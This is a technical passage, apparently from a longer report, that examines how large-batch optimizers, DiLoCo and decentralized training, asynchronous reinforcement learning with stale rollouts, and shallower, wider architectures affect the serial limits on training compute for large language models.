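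The largest tests come from NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3 billion, on 3 trillion tokens. They compared AdamW with batches of 25 million tokens to Muon with 25, 50 and 75 million. The runs with larger batches were behind at first but eventually overtook the others. On benchmarks, tripling Muon's batch made little difference:

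| Optimizer and batch size | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 25 million tokens | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Muon, 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Muon, 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
| Muon, 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

With the largest batch, the run takes about 40,000 steps instead of 120,000, plus extra steps at the start while the batch is still growing. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens gave a similar result. Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million, but scored worse in mathematics. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW became unstable and gained little when they enlarged its batch.

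These tests partly fill the gap in the evidence on sparse models. Under the 2024 baseline, the critical batch size for the 30-billion-parameter model would be about 10 million tokens, far below the 75 million that worked with Muon. The difference may be partly because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. With 6 of 128 experts active per token, each expert processes about 3.5 million tokens from a batch of 75 million. The attention layers and other shared parts process the whole batch, so they probably limit its size.

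However, the smallest batch in the comparison was already 25 million tokens, so the tests don't show how much data a smaller batch would have saved. The runs with larger batches also started with small ones and increased them, while the 25-million-token runs did not. Merrill and colleagues found that increasing the batch size this way can lower the loss by itself, so Muon may not be the only reason the larger batches did well.

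SOAP needed changes before it worked with large batches. To save computation, the standard version updates its rotated coordinates only about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. With batches of 12.5 million tokens, a 621-million-parameter model trained this way had repeated loss spikes but recovered. A dense 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Khona and colleagues attribute this to outdated curvature estimates, since the loss surface changes quickly early in training. Updating the coordinates at every step, with the newest gradient included, solved the problem, but SOAP must now run its most computationally intensive calculation at every step. With a further change to how it estimates correlations, SOAP did slightly better than Muon on another 30-billion-parameter sparse model, and both remained stable with batches of up to about 100 million tokens.

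If developers of the largest models could also triple their batch sizes by switching to Muon, the limits on training compute would rise ninefold. However, the NVIDIA runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, and the H100's utilization limit is 400,000 times higher.

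## Training copies apart and merging them occasionally

In all the runs described so far, the replicas combine their gradients at every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method in which replicas train separately for many steps before exchanging anything. They designed it for groups of chips with slow connections between them, such as data centers in different cities. If replicas can learn separately and then pool what they have learned, the method might also shorten the serial chain by letting some of the training happen in parallel.

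### One round of DiLoCo

At the start of a round, all M replicas have the same weights θ.

1. Each replica takes H ordinary steps on its own share of the data, usually with AdamW. Replica m ends up with weights θₘ.
2. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The replicas average these changes, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. All replicas start the next round from the result.

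The outer optimizer normally uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum v of past changes:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v),

where η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94, so Δ is 0.08. With η = 1 and no momentum, the new value is the average, 0.92. With momentum and η = 0.8, it is 0.878 after the first round, which is further than either replica went. If the replicas keep moving the weight in the same direction, v grows and so do the updates.

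### Counting the messages

In ordinary data-parallel training, replicas of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example exchange gradients at every step, a million times in total. If they instead exchange weight changes every 30 steps (H = 30), they do so about 33,000 times. With H = 500, they do so 2,000 times.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound for the time each exchange takes. With many chips, it is about twice the size of the model divided by the bandwidth, plus the latency. At 16 bits per number, each exchange for this model moves about 800 gigabytes, which takes about 640 seconds over a link with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 10 milliseconds. A million exchanges would take 20 years, 33,000 would take eight months, and 2,000 would take 15 days.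 Latency adds less than three hours to the total, even with an exchange at every step.

This count covers only the messages between replicas. A large replica is spread over many chips, which still have to combine their gradients after every local step. The run has a million exchanges within each replica and another 33,000 between replicas, all in sequence, so the serial chain becomes slightly longer. Each step also still runs through the same number of layers in sequence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists as an open question whether tensor and pipeline parallelism could achieve savings like DiLoCo's.

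DiLoCo can shorten the chain of sequential steps only if it makes a larger total batch useful. Suppose eight replicas share a total batch of 4 million tokens, so each processes 500,000 tokens per step. Training on 4 trillion tokens still takes a million steps. If each replica could process 4 million tokens per step instead, the total batch would be 32 million tokens and the run would take 125,000 steps.

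### Loss with one, two, four and eight replicas

Charles and colleagues tested how well DiLoCo works as models grow. They trained models of nine sizes on 20 tokens per parameter. For the seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size separately for each number of replicas. They used the results to predict good settings for the 4 billion and 10 billion parameter models. H was 30 in all the main experiments.

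The table gives the loss of ordinary data-parallel training and the difference with DiLoCo. A negative number means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
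| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas generally meant a higher loss, but the difference shrank as the models grew. A single replica did better than ordinary training. It had no other copy to merge with, so the improvement came from the outer momentum.

These differences are small but not negligible, because loss falls slowly with compute. On the fitted curve for ordinary training, offsetting a 0.3 percent higher loss takes about 6 percent more compute, and offsetting a 1.1 percent higher loss takes about 25 percent more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same study that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need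 about six times as much compute as a centralized run.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. The evidence is good up to 2.4 billion parameters and weaker beyond that. Their fitted curves predict that at 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with four replicas should have a loss about 0.3 percent lower than ordinary training, but in the actual run its loss was 0.3 percent higher. This gap was no smaller than at 2.4 billion parameters. The curves predicted the loss to within a few percent, which is not accurate enough to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a percent.

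Merging less often (a higher H) also raised the loss somewhat. Across values of H from 1 to 300, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. The exception was H = 1, which did worst. In a simulation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training needed about 127 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips busy half the time, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 2.

### What theory allows

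It isn't obvious that averaging separately trained copies should work at all. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, a short calculation shows why it does. The gradient is then a linear function of the weights, Aθ − b, and a local step on replica m is

θₘ ← θₘ − ε(Aθₘ − b + noiseₘ).

Taking the average over all replicas gives

average θ ← average θ − ε(A × average θ − b + average noise).

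This is exactly the step that one model would take if it averaged the gradients from all replicas. Merging after 30 steps therefore gives the same result as merging after every step. The results differ if the curvature varies, because the average of the gradients at several points is then not the gradient at the average point.

Blake Woodworth and co-authors compared local steps with a simple alternative that computes the same number of gradients between exchanges but uses them all for one large-batch step. They studied convex losses, which have no local minima apart from the global one. In 2020 they proved that local steps are better for quadratic losses but can be worse for other convex losses.

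A year later, Woodworth and co-authors found a limit that applies to every method of this kind. With M replicas, R rounds and H gradient computations in a row per round, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

c/(HR)² + s/√(MHR) + min(c/R², s/√(HR)).

Here c depends on the curvature and the distance to the minimum, and s depends on that distance and the gradient noise. The first two terms would remain even if the replicas exchanged gradients at every step. The last term arises because they exchange them only once per round, and it doesn't depend on M, so adding replicas cannot reduce it. In the worst case, a developer can do no better than choose between two simple strategies, which are to take R steps with very large batches or to take H × R steps on a single replica and ignore the rest.

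Language models seem to be far from this worst case. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because their loss isn't convex. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas with H = 30 matched ordinary training. The Gauss–Newton experiment by Abreu and colleagues suggests why. In their small models, one quadratic approximation of the loss remained useful for more than a thousand small steps. If the same holds for large models, replicas that merge every 30 or 100 steps should lose little.

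In the favourable case of a quadratic loss, M separate replicas behave like one ordinary run whose batch is M times as large as each replica's. They need as many steps as that run, and the same critical batch size applies to them. Any further reduction in steps has to come from the outer optimizer.

### Whether the total batch can grow

Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does. For a 10-billion-parameter model, their fitted scaling laws give a best total batch size about 2.1 times that of ordinary training with one replica, 3.3 times with two and 4.6 times with four. The ratio grows with model size, because the best batch size scales as the number of parameters to the power 0.28 in ordinary training, 0.48 with two replicas and 0.51 with four.

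The larger batches explain why the 4- and 10-billion-parameter runs could cut communication by a factor of more than 100 even though H was only 30. With four replicas, the run takes 4.6 times fewer steps and the replicas communicate only once every 30 steps, so the number of exchanges falls by a factor of about 140.

Only the 4.6-fold increase in batch size matters for the serial chain. The limits on training compute grow with the square of the batch size, so this increase would raise them about 21-fold if it held for the largest models. A single replica gives almost half of the factor of 4.6, which is consistent with the outer momentum contributing much of the benefit.

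The gain will probably be smaller, for two reasons. Both sides of the comparison use the batch size with the lowest loss, but the limits depend on the critical batch size, which is larger. The fitted rules are also rough. When used to predict the best batch size for the 2.4-billion-parameter model from the smaller models, they were off by a factor of up to about 1.6.

The size of the advantage also depends on how much large batches hurt ordinary training. In this study, doubling or quadrupling the batch clearly hurt ordinary training but hardly affected DiLoCo with one replica. But Merrill and colleagues quadrupled the batch of an ordinary OLMo run with almost no change in the final loss, although they trained on far more tokens per parameter. Khona and colleagues tripled the batch with Muon, without merging separate copies.

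An experiment at Google supports the same conclusion. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens. For half of the training compute, they increased the number of replicas from 4 to 16, which quadrupled the total batch. This cut the training time by 38 percent without lowering the average test scores. Ordinary training with the same larger batches also kept its scores, but it finished only 20 percent sooner because adding the new chips and exchanging gradients over long distances took time. In this case, DiLoCo made the larger batch easier to use, but the model could have learned from it with either method.

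### Replicas that don't wait for each other

In the original method, all replicas have to finish their local steps before any can continue, so one slow or broken replica holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* removes this requirement.

The system divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. While the replicas keep training, a central program collects a fragment from those that are ready, averages the changes and sends back the new version. Replicas that have processed more tokens since the last exchange count more in the average, in proportion to tokens² / steps.

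Merging only the replicas that are ready doesn't work well. The researchers tested this with eight replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. When the program merged as soon as one replica was ready, the average score on image tasks was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight. Waiting up to about one step for more replicas brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

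A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP, scored about the same as one trained the ordinary way. It scored 69.8 against 70.1 on text and 58.8 against 58.7 on images. Training with replicas also showed no clear disadvantage in models with up to 9 billion parameters. But a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 16 replicas than with four.

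Many replicas may be hard to merge because their changes have little in common. In their measurements, the changes from different replicas were almost at right angles to each other. The average of M such changes is shorter than each one by a factor of √M, or four for 16 replicas. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately, which restores the length. This helped considerably with 16 replicas, but lengthening the step can't add information about which direction is right.

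The main benefit is resilience to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. An ordinary run that can continue on fewer chips made progress only 59 percent of the time, because it had to pause and reorganize after each failure. With eight separate replicas, at least one was almost always training. The limits on a run grow with the square of the time available, so avoiding these interruptions would raise them almost threefold. However, the failures were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands of chips.

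Google DeepMind has also used the method across distant sites. According to its announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), it trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The announcement also reports 88 percent useful chip time under heavy failures, compared with 27 percent for ordinary training that stops completely whenever a chip fails. In the paper, a baseline that continues on fewer chips reaches 58 percent.

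### Training runs over the internet

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, where many contributors provide chips. Participants in decentralized runs often have only ordinary internet connections, so these runs have tested methods like DiLoCo on larger models than Google DeepMind has reported.

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit numbers for the exchanges. At its peak, 14 groups of eight H100s took part. They trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging their changes. INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, and INTELLECT-3 ran on a centralized cluster, so neither tested the same method at a larger scale.

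In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model in what they call the largest run of its kind. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join or leave at any time. A program tested whether each participant's contribution lowered the loss and selected up to 20 contributions per round. Participants took 30 local steps in 20 minutes, then exchanged their changes in 70 seconds, so communication took only about 5 percent of the time.

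To make this possible, each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is about 146 times less data than sending all the numbers in 32 bits. The participant kept whatever it hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round's changes. Without such a correction, compression to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent in Google's tests, compared with 0.09 percent for 4 bits.

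| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Steps between exchanges | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 100 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 30 | 67.1 |

Consilience, by Nous Research, exchanges heavily compressed updates at every step instead of taking local steps. Its score is about the same as random guessing on a test with four options per question. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B but did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 after training on almost twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center. The models also differ in data and other settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separate training.

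Covenant-72B shows that merging every 30 steps can produce a competent model with 72 billion parameters, but not that the method shortens the serial chain. Each participant used batches of about 393,000 tokens, and with 17 participants on average, the total batch was about 6.6 million tokens. The law by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 8.1 million tokens for ordinary training on 1.1 trillion tokens, so an ordinary run could probably have used the same batch size. The run was also far from the latency wall. Each step took about 40 seconds, while a chain of 320 multiplications at 9 microseconds each would take about 3 milliseconds.

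Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI found the same gap for the largest decentralized runs completed by the end of 2025. It estimated that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because it doesn't expect the projects to gather enough chips. The volunteer computing project Folding@home had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Infrastructure worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

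### Copies that meet only at the end

A developer could also let the copies train separately until the end of the run. Margaret Li, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a method called Branch-Train-Merge. They trained one small model for a while, then copied it and trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as legal documents or scientific papers, without any communication between them. Afterwards, they either averaged the copies' weights or kept all the copies and combined their predictions, relying more on the copies that suited the text being processed.

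In the largest experiment, 64 copies, each with 350 million parameters, predicted text as well as a single ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. The method also shortens the serial chain of training steps, because each copy processes only its own share of the text. With a fixed batch size per copy, the phase in which the copies train separately takes about 1/64 as many steps as one copy would need to process all the text.

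However, the benefit came from specialization. Copies trained on randomly divided text did poorly when combined, because each had learned from only a fraction of the data and combining their predictions did not make up for that. The method also produces a group of small models instead of one large one. The latency wall applies to each copy separately, so a developer could use 64 times as much compute in the same time, but could not train a single model beyond the wall this way.

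For averaging the weights at the end to work, the copies also had to start from the same weights. Networks that start from different random weights can use different neurons for the same purpose, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts.

In 2024, researchers at Meta reintroduced some joint training in a method called Branch-Train-MiX. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then put the copies' feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, into one sparse model as experts and averaged the remaining weights. Finally, they trained the combined model, including a new router. The copies had trained in parallel, but the updates in this final phase had to run one after another.

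## Reinforcement learning with outdated copies of the model

In pre-training, the stage described so far, the training text exists before the run begins. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data. It writes several attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts adds a third serial dependency to those between layers and between batches, because the model writes one token at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, and has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them.

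### How long an attempt takes

Suppose a model writes attempts of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second. Each attempt takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every update has to wait for attempts written with the newest weights, fewer than 8,000 updates fit into three months, even if scoring and training take no time. With more chips, the model can write more attempts at once, but each one still takes 1,000 seconds.

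Spreading the model over more chips can speed up generation only to a point. In a model with 120 layers, each token requires at least 240 multiplications in a row. At the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for each, the model can generate at most about 460 tokens per second. At that speed, about 36,000 updates would fit into three months, compared with the million steps of the pre-training example. Learning from a finished attempt is much faster, because all its tokens are already known and the chips can process them at the same time.

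Attempts also differ in length, and a synchronous run has to wait for the slowest. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model generated tokens at a rate almost proportional to the number of simultaneous attempts, up to about 128. Each chip therefore becomes less efficient as its shorter attempts finish. Adding chips makes this worse, since each starts with fewer attempts.

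The longest waits occur when models work as agents, using tools over many rounds. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median attempt in one such run took about 12 minutes, but 2 percent took more than an hour. About one update in five used at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours. A synchronous run that had to wait six hours for every fifth update could make at most 1,800 updates in three months.

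### One asynchronous update

Developers avoid much of this waiting by dividing the chips into two groups that work at the same time. One update in PipelineRL works as follows:

1. The generating chips write attempts and record the probability with which they chose each token.
2. A program scores each finished attempt.
3. Once there are enough attempts for a batch, the training chips calculate how likely the newest model would be to choose the same tokens.
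4. They compute the gradient, correct it for the difference between the old and new probabilities, and update the weights.
5. They send the new weights to the generating chips, which use them to continue their unfinished attempts.

A single attempt can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, with the oldest at the beginning.

In a common form of the correction, each token contributes

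min(c, p_new / p_old) × A × ∇log p_new

to the gradient. Here p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities under the old and new weights, and c is a cap. A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt was than others at the same problem. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, it is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, A is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

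Suppose the old model chose a token in a correct attempt with probability 0.20, and the new model would choose it with probability 0.25. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.25, so the token counts for 25 percent more, to make up for the old model choosing it less often than the new one would. If the probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.20, the ratio would be 20, and a few such tokens could dominate the batch. Piché and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 5, which makes the correction slightly inaccurate but much less noisy.

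GRPO and the older algorithm PPO use a stricter rule. They typically ignore a token in a successful attempt once its ratio exceeds about 1.2, because the model has already moved far enough in that direction. The token with a ratio of 1.25 would then have no effect.

The maximum staleness in a run is roughly the time needed to write the longest attempt divided by the time between updates. If a developer can tolerate a staleness of 8, they can update the model in the first example every 125 seconds instead of every 1,000, which allows about 62,000 updates in three months. Each attempt still takes just as long to write, but the number of updates that fit rises in proportion to the staleness the developer can tolerate.

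### Training in half the time

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared asynchronous training with a synchronous version of the same system. The experiments used up to 384 H800 GPUs, with three quarters of them generating attempts. Staleness was limited to 8 training steps for mathematics and 4 for programming, where each step contains several small updates. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

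| Parameters and task | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous | Speed-up | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion, programming | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.2 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion, programming | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.6 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The scores hardly changed, but the speed-up was smallest for the largest model. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the asynchronous system, because another synchronous program, veRL, was faster than the synchronous version of AReaL. The asynchronous system was 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as veRL. The runs were short, with 60 to 250 training steps, and the researchers used only one random seed.

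Fu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different staleness limits. Standard PPO keeps the new model close to the one that generated the attempts, which holds back learning if that older model is out of date. Their modified version keeps the new model close to the weights from just before the current training step, and uses a separate ratio to correct for the age of the attempts.

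| Largest staleness allowed | AIME 2024, standard PPO | AIME 2024, modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the modification, a staleness of up to 8 did little harm. Without it, a staleness of 4 did more harm than 8 or 16, which suggests that chance affected some of these results.

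Piché and colleagues used PipelineRL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s, and it reached the same scores during training about twice as fast as with a synchronous method. The synchronous method generated enough attempts for 32 updates at a time, and training diverged when they tried 64. The factor of two is approximate because they simulated the synchronous method in their own software and estimated its speed. Some tokens in PipelineRL were about 50 updates old, but the data as a whole stayed about as close to the current model as in a synchronous run with 8 updates per batch of attempts. Most tokens were much newer than the oldest ones because the generating chips received new weights after every update.

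*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments, in which researchers from Meta and several universities spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as compute increased, which let them separate how fast a method learns from the ceiling its success rate approaches. PipelineRL with a staleness of up to 8 approached a ceiling similar to or slightly higher than that of an alternative that wrote attempts for 8 updates at a time, and it needed less compute to get there. A staleness limit of 4 worked equally well.

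They used this method to train a dense 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and a sparse one, Llama 4 Scout, for about half as many. Both runs remained stable for more than 7,000 updates. Most attempts in the study had a limit of about 14,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, writing an attempt of that length before each of 7,400 updates would take 12 days, so even a synchronous run of this kind would be far from its serial limit.

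Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 also raised the estimated ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent, but the model needed about four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain. This trade-off suits a developer with many chips and little time.

### Asynchronous training of larger models

Several developers now use asynchronous training for their own models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system for programming and search tasks, which clips the ratio of new to old probabilities on both sides. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports a run with GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, a sparse model with 744 billion parameters, of which each token uses 40 billion. The run used 64 GPUs, half for writing attempts and half for training. Up to 128 attempts were in progress at once and each update used 64, so the model was updated at most about twice during an average attempt.

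*K2-Horizon* (2026) discards any attempt that contains a token more than five updates old. In the Beam run, the average token was five updates old. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit on the share of old tokens. Short attempts finish first, so a system that trains on attempts in the order they arrive initially gets too many short ones and might wrongly associate length with success. To prevent this, the developers choose batches by length as well as age.

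In sparse models, a tiny numerical difference between the generating and training chips can also send a token to different experts and change its probability considerably. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) tested two, four and eight updates per batch of attempts. Training was stable only with both clipping and routing replay, which reuses recorded choices of experts instead of letting the router choose again. Beam's developers froze the router's weights during reinforcement learning.

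These runs show that asynchronous training is practical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But a successful run doesn't show how much better the model would have been with fresh data. The best evidence on that still comes from the smaller controlled experiments.

Generation can still take most of the time in asynchronous training. In *PEARL* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software, writing attempts took 81.8 percent of the time, even with four times as many GPUs as training. Some staleness is avoidable, though. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that occur while the model is writing an attempt from those that occur while the finished attempt waits for the training chips. A developer can reduce the waiting by rejecting surplus attempts, but this doesn't shorten the time needed to write each one.

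### How stale the attempts can get

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,600 updates with each of several algorithms. Average accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of attempts rose from 4 to 16.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested training on one fixed set of attempts, without generating new ones. The average score on five mathematics tests was 42.6 with 314 updates and 44.2 with 1,259 smaller-batch updates on the same data. Although fresh attempts are better for a given number of updates, a developer who already has the attempts can still gain from more updates. In further tests with a fixed number of updates, occasional new attempts remained important.

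Stability depends as much on the learning rate as on the number of updates between copies. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, sending new weights to the generating copy only every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. Above it, the success rate eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, so a run that is still improving may already be unstable.

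This could cancel the benefit of staleness for the serial chain. If a run makes eight times as many updates in the same time, but each has to be an eighth as large, the total change to the model is no greater. Song and colleagues used GRPO without extra corrections for staleness, so algorithms that include them may do better. A developer whose learning rate is well below the limit can also increase staleness up to a point without lowering the learning rate.

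### Why pre-training is different

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, older copies of the model write the attempts, but the training chips always compute the gradient with the newest weights. This loosens the dependency between writing attempts and training on them. Each update must still wait for the previous one, which is the dependency that creates the latency wall in pre-training.

Pre-training uses existing text, so there are no attempts to generate in advance. To overlap successive batches, a developer would have to use gradients computed with old weights. The ratio of new to old probabilities can't correct the resulting error, because it corrects for how the weights affect which tokens are in the data, and pre-training text doesn't depend on the weights.

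Old gradients can force a developer to use a lower learning rate, as the two-weight valley from the discussion of optimizers shows. Ordinary gradient descent was stable there with learning rates of up to 0.02. If each gradient comes from weights one update old, the limit falls to 0.01, and if the weights are eight updates old, it falls to about 0.0018. Nine batches could then be in progress at once, but the run would need about eleven times as many updates, so it would take longer than with up-to-date gradients. Old gradients do less harm when noise, rather than curvature, limits the learning rate, but in that case the developer could combine the nine batches into one instead.

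Reinforcement learning also changes the weights slowly. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. With Adam, the learning rate roughly sets how far each weight can move in one update, so eight updates of reinforcement learning move a weight less than one update of fine-tuning. Pre-training usually uses even higher rates, so a staleness of 8 there would make the old and new weights differ much more than in any of these experiments.

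### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Developers of the largest models publish little about how they divide their compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A tenfold increase from DeepSeek's share would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of pre-training compute, but this calculation combines figures from different companies, and the figures date from 2025.

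Reinforcement learning also leaves less calendar time for pre-training, because it normally starts after pre-training has finished. If a developer has three months for both and reserves one for reinforcement learning, pre-training gets two months. The limits on pre-training compute grow with the square of the pre-training time, so they fall to 44 percent of what they would be with all three months.

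## Making models wider and shallower

The methods described so far try to reduce the number of steps in a run, or the time one part of the run waits for another. The other serial dependency is within each step, where every token has to pass through all the layers in turn. A developer can shorten this sequence by building a model with fewer but wider layers.

### What fewer layers would gain

The latency wall is inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers, so halving the depth allows a run four times as large. How much a developer can gain this way depends on how deep the largest models would otherwise be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated this from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained to find the compute-optimal ratio. The depths of those models follow

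layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 75 layers, close to the 80 in Llama 3 70B. For the 400-trillion-parameter model at Epoch AI's latency wall, it gives about 770, but Epoch AI assumed only 120. At this size, holding the depth at 120 layers instead of 770 raises the limit by a factor of (770/120)², or about 40.

That comparison keeps the model at 400 trillion parameters. But adding layers shrinks the largest model that can finish training in time, and a smaller model needs fewer layers. If batches stay at 4 million tokens and depth follows the formula, the limit is about 85 trillion parameters, 510 layers and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By this estimate, holding the depth at 120 layers allows a run with about 18 times as much compute.

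Making a model wider and shallower also raises the utilization limit. A shallower model has fewer pipeline stages and needs fewer microbatches to keep them busy, so each microbatch can contain more tokens. Its wider layers can also be split across more chips before the pieces become too small. If the batch grew as in the 2024 baseline but depth stayed at 100 layers instead of growing almost as fast, the formula would give a limit of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for H100s, instead of 2 × 10²⁸. The critical batch size shouldn't shrink, since Zhang and colleagues found that width and depth affect it similarly.

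The layers would have to be very wide. A Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a 400-trillion-parameter model with 770 layers would have a width of about 210,000. With 120 layers, the width would be about 530,000, more than 40 times that of GPT-3.

The formula closely fits the depths that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for their models, but they were not looking for the best depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that the formula may be "nothing more than a rule of thumb". They found little good research on how much the wrong shape hurts a model's performance.

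### How depth should grow with size

Many developers increase width and depth in a fixed ratio. The number of layers then grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, slightly faster than in the formula above. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory does not show that this practice is the best use of compute.

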